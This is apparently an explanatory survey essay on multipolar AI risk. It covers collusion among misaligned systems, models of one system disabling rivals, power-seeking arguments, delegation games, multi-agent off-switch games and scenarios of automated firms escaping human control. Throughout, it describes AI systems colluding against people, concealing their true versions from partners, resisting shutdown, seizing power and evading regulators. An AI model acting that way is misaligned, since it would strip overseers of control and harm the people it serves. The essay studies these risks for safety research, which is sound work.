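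On the Alignment Forum, Thane Ruthenis has argued the opposite case, that misaligned systems would ally against people even if they were also misaligned with one another. The reasoning is roughly that 20 systems much smarter than people would all see that fighting wastes resources they could divide. They could cooperate without liking one another's goals, as long as each preferred a share of everything to whatever people would leave it. They might also have ways of building trust that people lack, such as inspecting one another's code or jointly building a new system that pursues a compromise between their goals. This would produce a balance of power among the systems that excluded people.

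AI systems could trade without sharing goals, but each would need to know that the other will keep its side of the deal. This is hard to establish, which weakens the case for expecting an alliance between them. A system could read another neural network's code without understanding its intentions, and a system could show its partner an honest version of itself while keeping a different version elsewhere. If some of the systems were partly aligned, they might also form a coalition with people, which the other systems would have to take into account.

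Drexler's argument seems strongest for systems that answer a question and then stop. It is harder to apply to agents that run for weeks, keep notes and deal with the same partners repeatedly. Limiting communication does not fully prevent coordination, since Anthropic's pricing agents matched one another's prices even without a private channel.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume for most of their analysis that powerful systems won't manage to bargain. They draw on Fearon's work on the causes of war. Two sides that would both be better off settling may still fight if each has private information and a reason to lie about it, or if neither can trust the other to keep the agreement. A weaker system gains little by making concessions to a stronger one that could accept them and still attack later.

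The ability to make binding agreements would help AI systems avoid fighting one another, but it would also help them collude. If they lack this ability, people have less reason to fear collusion but more reason to fear war. This makes it hard to know whether people should want AI systems to be good at keeping promises to each other. The answer depends largely on whether people can be parties to the agreements too.

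Carlsmith also describes a failure that involves no agreement between the systems. The system at company A goes rogue, and people ask the system at company B to help stop it, but company B's system has separately stopped taking orders. He suggests people could reduce their dependence on such systems by giving some of the checking to AI that isn't an agent or whose goals are limited to short tasks, and by using ordinary software whose properties they can verify.

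### When one system pulls ahead

Other systems cannot check a system that can disable them all. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's "polarity problem" is the question of whether one powerful system or several will shape the future. They ask this about systems that plan strategically and seek power, and their models assume that such systems exist.

Their simplest model has a leader that tries to disable a second system permanently, and a follower that tries to protect itself first. The outcome depends on the follower's lag behind the leader, the time the leader needs to prepare an attack, and the time the follower needs to prepare a defence. The leader ends up alone if

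attack time < lag + defence time

Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 10. If the follower lags by 15 days, its defence is ready on day 25 and it survives. If it lags by 25 days, its defence would be ready on day 35, five days after the attack.

The follower is at a disadvantage because it has to make up for its late start. The leader wins if either this lag or the time needed for defence is longer than the attack time, even if the other is almost zero.

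Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give two examples of how to use the model when the times are uncertain. Someone who is fairly confident that the lag will be months, and that attack and defence will take days, might arrive at a probability of at least 92% that one system ends up alone. If the lag averages 15, the attack time 30 and the defence time 3, in the same unit and with modest uncertainty, the probability is only about 0.3%. These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts. The model mostly shows which quantities we would need to know, and we don't know any of them well.

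They do give a reason to think that attacks might be faster, at least at first. If a computer network has ten flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have time to find one at random, the defender will have fixed the flaw the attacker found only one time in ten. With far more resources, the defender could find nearly all the flaws, and the advantage might shift to defence.

The model leaves out how quickly capabilities grow. It assumes that both systems take equally long to develop, so development time drops out of the comparison. Bostrom thought the pattern of growth could matter a great deal. In his example, one project is six months ahead of another. Each needs nine months to get from human-level AI to the "crossover", the point after which the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. The leader reaches strong superintelligence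 in month 12, but the follower doesn't reach even the crossover until month 15. The gap in capability becomes enormous even though the lead stays at six months.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's basic model can't capture this, because in it an attack's success depends only on timing, not on how strong the two sides are. They acknowledge that the result might differ in a model where strength affects the odds.

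How much a lead matters depends on how long an effective attack takes to prepare. A three-month lead is decisive if preparation takes a week but harmless if it takes a year. Release dates are an imperfect measure of the lead, since a company can use a model internally before anyone else has access to it. A defender who relies on openly available models may also be further behind than the leader's closest commercial rival.

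In the more complex models, systems decide whether attacking is worthwhile. If a failed attack carries no penalty, a leader will attack whenever it has any chance of winning. It will be more cautious if others can retaliate or refuse to trade. Uncertainty about who is ahead also makes systems more restrained, because a system that attacks without building a defence may turn out to be the follower and be struck first.

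Having more rivals helps too. If a leader has an 80% chance of disabling each of five rivals, and these chances are independent, its chance of disabling all five is only 33%. This is a point in favour of having many systems, as long as the rivals don't all share the same weakness.

But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein don't conclude that more companies should build such systems. More projects make it harder for humanity to decide not to build power-seeking AI at all, and harder to catch a dangerous system before it escapes. They also don't apply their models to conflicts between AI and people, which they expect to look more like conventional war. People could lose such a conflict even if no AI system defeated the others.

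### Whose values a balance of power would protect

If several systems stay roughly equal in power but none of them holds your values, you might not be much better off than under a single misaligned system.

The worry rests on value fragility, the idea that two sets of values that differ only slightly can favour very different worlds when someone optimises hard for one of them. Gao and colleagues measured something similar on a small scale. The standard example of a badly aligned superintelligence is one that fills the universe with paperclips. Several such systems might fill it with paperclips, staples and drawing pins, which would be no better for people.

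Having more systems would make it more likely that one of them shares your values. But if small differences matter as much as value fragility implies, even a fairly large number of systems might not include a close enough match. Rivals might also keep one another from going to extremes, or their interactions might lead to something healthier than any of them wanted. Anyone who expects this would need to explain why a compromise among other parties would be good for someone who had no part in it.

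The competition theorem provides part of this argument, because it shows that a user can do well even when no provider shares her values. But she does well because she makes the decision. We can see how much this matters by adding two options to the first example, each worth 0 to the user. Provider A values one at 20 and the other at −20, and provider B does the reverse. The providers' values still average exactly to the user's, so the theorem still applies.

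If the two systems divide the world and each does as it likes with its own half, each chooses the new option that it values at 20, and the user gets 0 from both. The systems' values have not changed, but they no longer need to persuade her.

### Would the systems seek power at all?

The most serious of these dangers involve systems that try to take power from people. Carlsmith argues that for a system to do this, it must be able to make plans and stick to them, and it must know enough about the world to consider seizing power. It must also care about the effects of its actions over a long enough period to gain power and use it. A system that has ten minutes to finish a coding task has little time to steal extra computing power, even if that would help. Finally, seizing power must look better to the system, all things considered, than the best alternative.

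Carlsmith expects developers to build systems that meet the conditions on planning and long-term goals, or come close, because people want assistants that can carry out complicated projects. He is less sure that seizing power would look worthwhile to these systems. He compares their decision to that of an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, but she would have to lie and steal, and then spend her life in hiding. If she fails, she may go to prison. Her choice depends on how much she wants the money, how she feels about stealing, how much she fears getting caught, and how happy she is with her current life.

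Other AI systems can discourage a system from trying to take over the world by making success less likely and the consequences of failure worse. They matter much less if the system could take over easily and in many different ways, because it would face little risk of failure and could choose a method that avoided anything it disliked doing. Even a mild preference for having power might then be enough to make it try.

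Carlsmith thinks the first superintelligence might be in this position, especially if progress is very fast, but somewhat weaker systems would already exist, and people could use them to improve security and watch for trouble. He is more pessimistic about whether people can avoid depending on powerful AI systems taken together. He expects that, by default, people will reach a point where they stay in control only if they keep restricting what these systems can do or the systems choose not to seize power.

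In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) questions whether we have good reason to expect systems to want that much power. He distinguishes three claims: that power would help agents achieve many different goals, that agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Only the last and strongest claim supports the prediction of catastrophe.

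Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. A system could likewise benefit from power and still not seek it at humanity's expense.

He grants that AI systems will probably be misaligned to some extent, but a system that cares slightly too much about green tea is misaligned without posing much of a threat. He adds that many of the best-known cases of misgeneralisation involve very simple agents, and that language models understand a good deal about morality. When he asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence searching for a cancer cure, it refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research.

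A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about how an agent would behave when it had a strong incentive to succeed. The models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested still exploited loopholes some of the time after being explicitly told not to. But claiming credit for someone else's sale is very different from disempowering humanity, and Thorstad is right to ask for an argument connecting the two.

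In 2021, Turner and colleagues proved that, in a certain class of decision problems, keeping more options open tends to be the best policy for most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes. "Most" here means most of the ways to rearrange a given set of rewards among the outcomes. An agent that shuts down has no options left, so most of these assignments favour avoiding shutdown.

Thorstad doubts that such rearrangements reveal much about real agents. He imagines he could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and that he values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. If we shuffled these values at random, helping her would have the highest value only a quarter of the time. But people don't get their values from a random shuffle, so this doesn't show that he is lucky not to be a criminal. AI systems don't get theirs that way either, if their training is at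 all well designed.

The result also depends on how we describe shutdown. Thorstad replaces the single state of being shut down with a large network of harmless states, in which the agent might count sheep forever. By the same reasoning, most reward assignments would now favour entering that network and staying there. If that seems absurd, he argues, we shouldn't put much weight on counting options in the original problem either.

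These objections expose gaps in the arguments for power-seeking, but they aren't evidence that future systems will be safe. Training doesn't choose goals at random, but it can still predictably produce the wrong one, as it did with the agent that learned to follow its partner. If Thorstad is right, people have less need for AI systems that can stop one another from taking over. They would still have to worry about ordinary collusion, which doesn't require a desire for power. An instruction to maximise profit was enough to lead Anthropic's pricing agents to collude.

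## Formal models of people who each delegate to their own system

Anthropic's pricing agents are one example of systems that harmed other people by loyally serving separate principals. Game theory can't measure how common such cases are, but it can show which conditions produce a bad outcome and what would have to change to avoid it.

### Four kinds of delegation

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, sort the ways of handing work to AI by the number of people and the number of systems. A company can count as one person if its members agree well enough for a system to treat it as one. Someone has to specify something different in each case:

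| Who delegates to what | Example | What someone has to specify |
|---|---|---|
| One person to one system | A homeowner with an assistant | What this person wants |
| One person to several systems | A manager with an agent team | The overall aim, and sub-tasks that together achieve it |
| Several people to one system | Neighbours who share a heating system | Whose wishes count, and how to combine them |
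| Several people to several systems | Four furniture makers with a buying agent each | What each firm wants, and how the agents should treat one another |

The meaning of "aligned" is fairly clear only in the first row. With several systems, it could mean that each one serves its own principal, or that all of them together serve everyone. Critch and Krueger therefore prefer to write about delegation.

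They expect the situation in the first row to become the one in the last soon after anyone learns to delegate well to a powerful system. Outsiders will want a share of the control, and the creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators can make money by selling copies, and other laboratories will want to build their own systems. Language models have developed in roughly this way.

As a result, progress on the first row can do harm. If developers learn to make a system serve one person and sell it to millions, the systems will start to interact before anyone has studied how. Critch and Krueger cite the Montreal Protocol, which banned the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as a hopeful precedent. Governments signed it only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. Their worrying precedent is the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, in which competing firms' trading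 algorithms interacted in a way nobody had planned. Critch and Krueger don't predict which precedent AI will follow, and recommend working out the technical problems of the last row in advance.

### Delegation games

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which each principal has one agent and only the agents act. One table lists what each outcome is worth to the agents, and another lists what it is worth to the principals.

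In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beach road. Each car's objective gives 6 points for the motorway and 2 for the beach road. If both cars take the same road, each loses 3 points on the motorway or 2 on the beach road. The motorway scores higher whatever the other car does, so both take it and get 3 points each. If one had taken the beach road, they would have averaged 4. A passenger who wanted to see the sea has a separate problem, because the car's objective didn't match what that passenger wanted.

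Sourbut and colleagues measure four things, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

- *Individual alignment* compares an agent's preferences with its principal's over all outcomes, including those that will never happen. It is 1 if the preferences are identical and 0 if they are opposite. Multiplying all of someone's values by ten doesn't change what they prefer, so the measure first puts both sets of values on a standard scale.
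- *Individual capability* is how well an agent responds to what the others do. If it could get anything from 0 to 10 points given their choices, and it gets 9, its capability is 0.9.
- *Collective alignment* compares each agent's preferences with those of an imaginary agent that cares only about the group's average payoff. It is 1 if all the agents want the same things.
- *Collective capability* is how far the agents get from the worst Nash equilibrium towards the best outcome available. It makes no difference whether they do so by talking, by making promises or by following a norm.

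Any combination of the four is possible. The main theorem limits the principals' loss *L*, which is the gap between the highest average payoff they could have had and the one they get:

L ≤ (4K/n) Σ mᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r[(w₀ − wₑ) + (1 − CC)(w* − w₀)] + R

The first term covers misaligned agents. Here *n* is the number of principals, IAᵢ is the alignment of agent *i*, mᵢ is the strength of its principal's preferences, and *K* is a constant that depends on how one measures distance between preferences. Inside the square brackets, the first part covers the agents' individual mistakes and the second covers their failure to work together. The best average payoff available to the agents is w*, their average payoff in the worst equilibrium is w₀, and the lowest average payoff they might settle for given their actual skill is wₑ. CC is their collective capability, and the factor *r* converts the agents'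 points into the principals'. The remainder *R* is zero if all the agents use the same conversion rate or have identical preferences.

Collective alignment also limits how good the outcome can be. In the driving example, each car would ideally get 6 points, but they can't both have the motorway to themselves, so the best available average is 4.

Sourbut and colleagues found that perfectly aligned and perfectly capable agents can still fail to give their principals the highest total value. Suppose Ann's agent and Ben's agent choose together between a plan worth 4 to Ann and nothing to Ben, and one worth nothing to Ann and 5 to Ben. The second plan has the higher total. But if Ann's agent records all her values at double size, the first plan counts for 8, and the agents choose it. Ann's agent is still perfectly aligned with her, because doubling the numbers doesn't change her preferences. Perfect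 agents always reach at least an efficient outcome, meaning one where nobody can gain unless someone else loses. Which efficient outcome they reach depends on how much weight each principal carries, and even a perfect account of what each person wants doesn't determine those weights.

They also tested the model on randomly generated games with about ten outcomes each. The principals did better as each of the four measures rose, and alignment mattered more than capability, probably because coordinating is easy in such small games. Alignment was also much easier to estimate from limited data. To estimate capability, an observer has to see the agents act both separately and together.

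The formal model gives each agent one fixed set of preferences, but real agents may be harder to describe this way. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) tested nine frontier models on simulated dilemmas, such as whether to stop a chemical leak without the manager's approval. Rewording a dilemma without changing its substance shifted how often a model chose a given action by up to 99 percentage points. An alignment score from one wording may therefore reveal little about how the model would act under another.

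### Perfect service and a poor result

Two furniture makers share a loading yard, and each has an agent that books time there. An agent can share, by booking only the slots its firm needs, or grab, by booking extra ones just in case. The payoffs to firm A and firm B, in that order, are those of a standard prisoner's dilemma:

| | B's agent shares | B's agent grabs |
|---|---|---|
| **A's agent shares** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
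| **A's agent grabs** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose each agent pursues exactly its firm's goals and never makes a mistake. If B's agent shares, A's agent gets 5 by grabbing and 3 by sharing. If B's agent grabs, A's agent gets 1 by grabbing and nothing by sharing. Grabbing is better either way, and the same is true for B's agent. Both therefore grab, and the firms get a total of 2 instead of the 6 they would get if both shared.

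By the theorem's measures, individual alignment and individual capability are both 1, so the terms for misalignment and individual mistakes are 0. Collective capability is 0 because the agents ended up at the worst equilibrium. The remaining term is (1 − 0) × (3 − 1) = 2, which equals the firms' actual loss in average payoff.

The loss can be far larger. If each firm got 99 when both shared and 1 when both grabbed, and a lone grabber got 100 while the other firm got nothing, the agents would still both grab. Sourbut and colleagues prove that perfectly loyal and capable agents can lose a share of the possible payoff arbitrarily close to 100%, even in a game with only one equilibrium.

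Both agents could instead have the sum of the two firms' payoffs as their objective. Each agent would then value the outcome at 6 if both share, 5 if one shares and 2 if neither does. Sharing would be better whatever the other agent does, so each firm would get 3, three times what it gets with loyal agents. Yet each agent's alignment with its own firm would fall from 1 to about 0.45, by the method that Sourbut and colleagues used in their experiments.

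Both firms would therefore prefer every agent to be impartial, but each firm chooses only its own agent's objective. A selfish agent always grabs and an impartial one always shares, so the choice of objective has the same payoffs as the choice of action and is also a prisoner's dilemma. If B chooses an impartial agent, A gets 5 with a selfish agent and 3 with an impartial one. If B chooses a selfish agent, A gets 1 with a selfish agent and 0 with an impartial one. Each firm does better with a selfish agent whatever the other chooses, so both choose selfish agents and again get 1 each.

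(Economists study choices of this kind as strategic delegation, for example when a company's owners set a manager's bonus with competitors in mind. Sourbut and colleagues leave them out of their model.)

A developer that sold only impartial agents would therefore probably lose customers to one that sold loyal agents. The argument assumes that the payoffs include everything the principals care about. If each firm valued the other's payoff more than two-thirds as much as its own, it would want an agent that shares, and the dilemma would disappear. Friends and relatives may care about each other that much, but competing firms rarely do.

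### Repetition, commitments and contracts

If the agents expect to meet again, each can make its behaviour depend on what the other did before. Suppose each agent shares until the other grabs, and then grabs for ever. After every round, there is a probability *p* that they will play another. An agent that always shares can expect 3/(1 − *p*) points in total. One that grabs in the first round gets 5 points then and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Sharing gives the higher expected total if *p* is more than one-half.

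Repeated interaction gives loyal agents a reason to cooperate without any change to their objectives. But they have to recognise each other, so it works poorly for agents that can disappear and come back under a new identity. It also fails if the agents know which round will be the last. Both have reason to stop cooperating in that round, so neither has anything to lose by doing so in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

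Commitment can help even in a single meeting. Suppose a conditional agent shares only if it can verify that the other agent will share too. Two conditional agents get 3 each, but if one meets a selfish agent, it grabs and gets 1. If firm B has a conditional agent, firm A gets 3 by also choosing a conditional agent and only 1 by choosing a selfish agent. The firms can then settle on good objectives without trusting each other, as long as their agents can check each other's intentions. Checking intentions is as hard here as it is for systems that want to collude.

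The firms could instead sign a contract that fines any firm whose agent grabs. A fine of more than 2 points makes sharing the better choice in every case, but enforcing it requires proof of what happened. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) takes a list of the obstacles from economics. One party may be unable to find out before the deal what sort of agent it is dealing with, or to see afterward what the agent did. Even if both firms can see what happened, they may be unable to prove it to a court. A contract about bookings looks easier to enforce than one about objectives, because the yard keeps a log of its bookings but has no comparable record of what an agent was trying to do.

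All these remedies change the game. Sourbut and colleagues remark that defecting is the only sensible choice in a true prisoner's dilemma, and that agents with better ways of cooperating wouldn't have faced one in the first place. A good outcome then depends less on the agent's objective and more on the rules and institutions around it.

The remedies can also hurt outsiders, since they would help sellers' agents keep prices high. The model counts only the welfare of the principals, so it treats a cartel as a success. (Competition between automated firms can also hurt outsiders when no one makes an agreement, as the next section describes.)

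### Agreements that do not match

Agents that want to cooperate still have to agree on how to divide the gains. Suppose the two furniture makers could save 100 euros a day by sharing a lorry. Firm A sends 70% of the parcels. Its developer trained its agent to divide savings in proportion to use, so the agent asks for 70 euros. Firm B's developer trained its agent to divide savings equally, so that agent asks for 50 euros. The agents fail to reach a deal because their demands add up to 120 euros, more than the lorry would save.

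Both standards are reasonable. Each agent would also have passed its tests, because developers often train and test an agent against copies of itself, and two agents with the same standard always agree. Jesse Clifton, who studies conflict between AI systems, calls this the equilibrium-selection problem. Any division of the 100 euros is an equilibrium, because if an agent expects the other to insist on its share, the best it can do is accept the rest. The agents can't work out which division to expect from rationality alone. If their developers trained them separately, they may expect different divisions and fail to agree, even though both would have preferred an agreement to none.

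Making the agents more flexible only partly solves the problem. If A's agent always gives way in a dispute, B has a reason to send an agent that demands 90. The agents could instead always meet halfway between their standards, which would give A 60 and B 40. But then A gains by adopting a more extreme standard. If A's agent claims that fairness requires a 90–10 split, meeting halfway between that and equal shares gives A 70 and B 30.

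The developers could agree on a standard before they train the agents. They would face the same dispute themselves, but they would have more time and could choose before knowing which firms the standard will favour. One agreement could also cover millions of later deals. Specifying the objective of firm A's agent therefore requires deciding which agreements it should accept, as well as fully describing what the firm wants. That decision works only if it is compatible with the decisions other developers have made.

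Repetition makes the problem worse in one respect. It lets the agents sustain cooperation, but usually in many different ways that favour different parties, so the agents have more to disagree about.

### Agents that accept correction, alone and together

So far, each agent has acted with no human check. One might hope to avoid the worst results by building corrigible agents, which let people correct them or switch them off.

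The off-switch game, a 2017 model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, gives a reason why an agent might let a person decide whether it acts. The agent can act, switch itself off, or wait for the person's decision. If it isn't sure whether the action would help, waiting is useful because the person will allow a good action and stop a bad one. An agent that is unsure and thinks the person never makes mistakes will always be willing to wait.

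People do make mistakes, which weakens the incentive. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, work out by how much when the agent's uncertainty follows a normal distribution. Let μ be the value that the agent expects from acting, σ its uncertainty (the standard deviation), and β a measure of how erratically the person decides. The agent waits as long as

|μ| ≤ σ²/2β

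With σ and β both equal to 1, the system waits if it expects a value between −0.5 and 0.5, acts without asking if it expects a higher value, and switches itself off if it expects a lower one.

They then consider two such agents that share one principal. In their example, a marketing manager oversees two agents, each in charge of one advertising campaign. Running both campaigns splits the budget 40/60, so the result is worth 0.4 times the first campaign's value plus 0.6 times the second's. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48. Alone, each agent would wait for the manager, because 0.48 is below 0.5. With two agents, the only equilibrium in which neither chooses at random is for both to launch without asking.

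To see why, suppose the second agent launches. If the first agent waits, the manager may decide to run only the second campaign, which the first agent expects to lose money. Launching its own campaign would move 40% of the budget out of the second. The first agent therefore expects the difference its launch makes to be worth 0.4 × 0.48 + 0.4 × 0.48 = 0.384. Its uncertainty about that difference has a variance of only 0.32, so the limit for waiting falls to 0.16. The same reasoning gives the second agent an expected gain of 0.576 and a limit of 0.36.

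Agrawal and colleagues prove that the problem can't arise if the values of the agents' actions add up. In that case, any number of agents that would each wait alone also wait together. But a small interaction between the actions is enough to break this result. If two actions together are worth 0.15 more than the sum of their separate values, an agent that expects 0.4 from its own action expects 0.55 when the other agent acts, and it stops waiting. Agrawal and colleagues report similar failures with many other ways of combining the values and consider such failures normal, though they left most of the supporting plots for a longer version of the paper.

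This result doesn't depend on selfish agents, since both agents and the manager receive the same payoff. The agents differ only in their beliefs. In the model, they can't communicate, they choose at the same time, and each knows the other's beliefs without revising its own. The last assumption is hard to accept for two agents with the same goal. If each learned that the other was pessimistic about its campaign, both should become less confident and might start waiting again.

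The definition of a corrigible group is also strict. A group fails if an agent would rather not wait in even one equilibrium. Switching itself off without asking also counts as a failure, and some of the plotted failures are of this much less worrying kind.

In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues give an example with two principals, countries whose AI systems have each detected a threat to undersea cables. If both systems wait for their governments, each country gets 6, and if both act at once, each gets 3. If only one system acts, its country gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each system does best to wait if it expects the other to wait, and to act if it expects the other to act. This is again a problem of equilibrium selection, as with the shared lorry. Two corrigible systems could avoid the worse outcome, but only if each is confident that the other will wait.

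Their theorems cover only agents that share a principal, and though they expect groups with several principals to be harder to keep corrigible, they haven't proved it. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, had already studied a simpler model in which two agents can always ask a person for supervision. They derived what a defending agent would need to believe about the game and human rationality to keep asking while it faces an adversary.

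Getting even one agent to wait may be harder than these models assume. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, studied an agent that knows things its principal doesn't. Even when the agent shares the principal's goal and the principal is perfectly rational, it is sometimes best for the agent to avoid being switched off. (The failure in groups may extend beyond the models too. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, cites the result alongside real cases in which safeguards designed for single agents failed against groups.)

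### When the principals disagree

Replacing the two agents with a single system that serves both principals could avoid both the prisoner's dilemma and the mismatch of standards. But the system's designers would have to combine what the principals want into one objective, and social choice theorems limit how well anyone can do that.

Suppose five neighbours share a system that decides how to spend the building's savings. Three of them rank a new roof first, a new boiler second and a lift last. The other two rank the boiler first, the lift second and the roof last. The system uses a Borda count, which gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second. The roof gets 6 points, the boiler 7 and the lift 2, so the system orders a boiler.

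Taking the lift off the list changes the result, because the roof beats the boiler by three votes to two in a straight choice. Including the lift decided the outcome even though it had no chance of winning and nobody's preference between the roof and the boiler changed. The three roof supporters can also get their way by lying. If they claim to prefer the lift to the boiler, the roof still gets 6 points, the lift rises to 5 and the boiler drops to 4, so the roof wins.

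Other rules have other faults. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet all of the following conditions:

1. It always produces a consistent ranking.
2. If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the combined ranking.
3. The order of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.
4. No single person's ranking always prevails.

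The Borda count breaks the third condition, as the lift showed. Majority votes between pairs of options break the first, because with some sets of preferences the roof would beat the boiler, the boiler the lift, and the lift the roof. Gibbard and Satterthwaite later proved that if a rule picks one winner without using chance, and at least three options could win, then either one person always decides the winner or someone will sometimes gain by misstating their preferences.

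These results apply to AI training as well as to votes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. Libert and colleagues cite research showing that this method in effect uses a Borda rule to combine the raters' preferences. A developer may therefore have chosen an aggregation rule without realising it.

The theorems still leave designers several options. Arrow's result concerns rankings, so it need not apply to a system that also knows how strongly people feel. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if the system and every person follow the standard rules for rational choice under risk, and the system always respects unanimous preferences, then its values must be a weighted sum of the people's values. His theorem doesn't determine the weights. Choosing them requires comparing one person's gain with another's loss, which is the problem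 that arose when Ann's agent doubled her numbers.

Designers can also fall back on unanimity, which Libert and colleagues consider the part of preference aggregation that survives the impossibility results. They require only that a system never choose an option if everyone affected prefers another and everyone with the relevant authority permits that alternative. This rules out some very bad decisions, but it doesn't settle the choice between the roof and the boiler, because somebody would prefer the other whichever one the system buys.

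### One system per person

Giving each neighbour their own system seems to avoid these problems, because each system has only one person's wishes to learn and no one has to design a common objective. This works well for matters that affect only one person, such as the temperature of a bedroom.

When people's choices affect one another, the conflict comes back. In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen showed that giving people the final say over certain matters of their own can clash with respecting unanimous preferences. In the loading yard, for example, suppose each firm has the final say over its own agent's bookings. Firm A's right rules out the outcome in which both agents share, because A would rather grab. The outcomes in which only one agent shares are ruled out too, because the firm whose agent shares would rather grab. That leaves only the outcome in which both grab, but both firms would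 prefer that both share, so no outcome respects both the firms' rights and their unanimous preference.

The firms can escape this problem by agreeing to limit their own rights, which requires their agents to bargain. The weights that Harsanyi left open then depend largely on what each side would get without a deal. Suppose two people can divide 100 euros, and one of them would have 40 euros if the talks failed. In a standard bargaining solution, that person gets the 40 plus half of the remaining 60, for a total of 70 euros, and the other gets 30. The first person gets more because of this fallback, even though nobody decided that their interests deserved more weight. Differences in the quality of the two people's agents would shift the result further.

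A designer who combines preferences in a single system has to choose the weights openly, and people can argue about that choice. Bargaining hides the choice, but it lets each person refuse a deal that would leave them worse off than no deal. People may reasonably prefer that protection if they don't trust the designer. It does little for people who have few alternatives, and nothing for those left out of the bargaining. LaCroix points out that a system can transparently pursue a well-specified objective while serving one group of people at the expense of others.

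One measure of disagreement supports the view that giving people separate systems doesn't remove it. *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) defines misalignment in a population as the chance that two randomly chosen members, human or AI, have incompatible goals. It is highest when the population is evenly divided. Among 100 people split equally between two incompatible goals, the formula gives 50.5%. If each person gets a perfectly loyal agent, the population grows to 200 with the same even split, and misalignment barely changes, falling to 50.3%.

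The measure should not be used as a target, though. If all 100 agents adopted the goal of the same half of the people, misalignment would fall to 37.7%, even though the other half would have no agent pursuing their goals.

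## Scenarios of harm from competition among automated firms

Researchers have mostly used scenarios to think about what happens when thousands of firms, each under pressure from the others, hand more and more of their work to AI over many years. A scenario traces one possible course of events step by step. A game between two firms over a loading yard ends after a few moves, so it can't show changes across so many firms and years.

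### Getting what you can measure

*What failure looks like* (2019), an early and much-discussed scenario by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes a world in which many widely used AI systems are very good at achieving whatever people can measure. Christiano doubts that catastrophe will begin with one powerful system surprising its makers.

Suppose a campaigner wants Bob to vote for Alice. She can try many messages and keep the ones that work. If she instead wants to help Bob decide whether Alice would build the society he hopes for, trial and error helps little because she can't quickly measure whether she has succeeded. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so it widens the gap between how well people can pursue goals that are easy to measure and how well they can pursue other goals. In this scenario, police forces learn to reduce complaints by hiding their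 failures, and companies earn more of their profits by manipulating customers. Investors try to do some good with those profits, but their advisers only convince them that they have succeeded.

This resembles Gao and colleagues' curve, but at the scale of a society. The proxies help at first, and people correct them when they go wrong. As the systems grow more complex, correcting the proxies also requires AI, which again pursues something measurable. A country that slows down falls behind its rivals. People do get richer for a while, so there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

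By then it may also be too late to go back. On AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk, Christiano compared the AI systems to 100 billion employees. Once these systems do most of the world's work, people have no other workforce to turn to, and the systems could stop them from reversing the change.

The second half of Christiano's story adds systems that seek influence for its own sake. Such a system would do well in training, because good performance is how it gains influence. Favouring systems that seem trustworthy would teach it to seem trustworthy. Later in the story, a war or a serious cyberattack sets off a wave of failures from which people can't recover, and these systems no longer have a reason to cooperate. Having many systems gives little protection against this correlated failure, because any system sophisticated enough to police the others might also seek influence. Christiano doesn't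 know how often training would produce such systems. He presents both halves of the story as what might happen if researchers fail to solve intent alignment.

### The production web

Critch, who wrote ARCHES with Krueger, put competition at the centre of his scenario. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, published in 2021, he describes a "production web" that destroys humanity although no single person, company or AI system is the cause. It develops as follows:

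1. Competing software companies sell assistants that recommend more profitable business decisions. Managers find that the software can run their staff directly.
2. Companies that keep human decision-makers fall behind, so nearly every industry adopts the software.
3. Mostly automated companies in materials, construction and utilities trade with one another. Together with robotic manufacturers, they can soon operate without any outside supplier.
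4. One of them develops software that can do engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, machines replace almost all the workers, who receive generous retirement packages.
5. Banks are too slow for these companies, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail. Goods are so cheap that nobody can show in court that consumers have suffered.
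6. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or just keeping them quiet. By the time people agree that there is a problem, they depend on the companies' facilities, which are also well defended.
7. The companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

Critch explains in some detail why firms automate and how regulators lose track of them. He says much less about why firms that once sold cheap houses and food would end up consuming the air, and the main objection to his story starts from that step.

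He retells the story with different details but the same ending. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate too, and governments demand regular reports on how the companies benefit society. Countries with looser rules then attract the companies and boom, and stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind.

Critch calls the common element a *robust agent-agnostic process*. A group of friends walking to a restaurant is an example. The process is robust because if one friend stops to look in a shop window, the rest keep walking and she catches up. It is agent-agnostic because it doesn't matter who walks in front. It may be easier to keep one friend away from the restaurant by changing the whole group's mind than by changing hers alone.

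In the production web, the process is competitive pressure to produce. It works as a control loop, since faster producers grow and slower ones disappear, whichever companies they happen to be. If a regulator shuts down one company, another can take over its customers. (Critch warns against treating the process itself as an agent with aims.)

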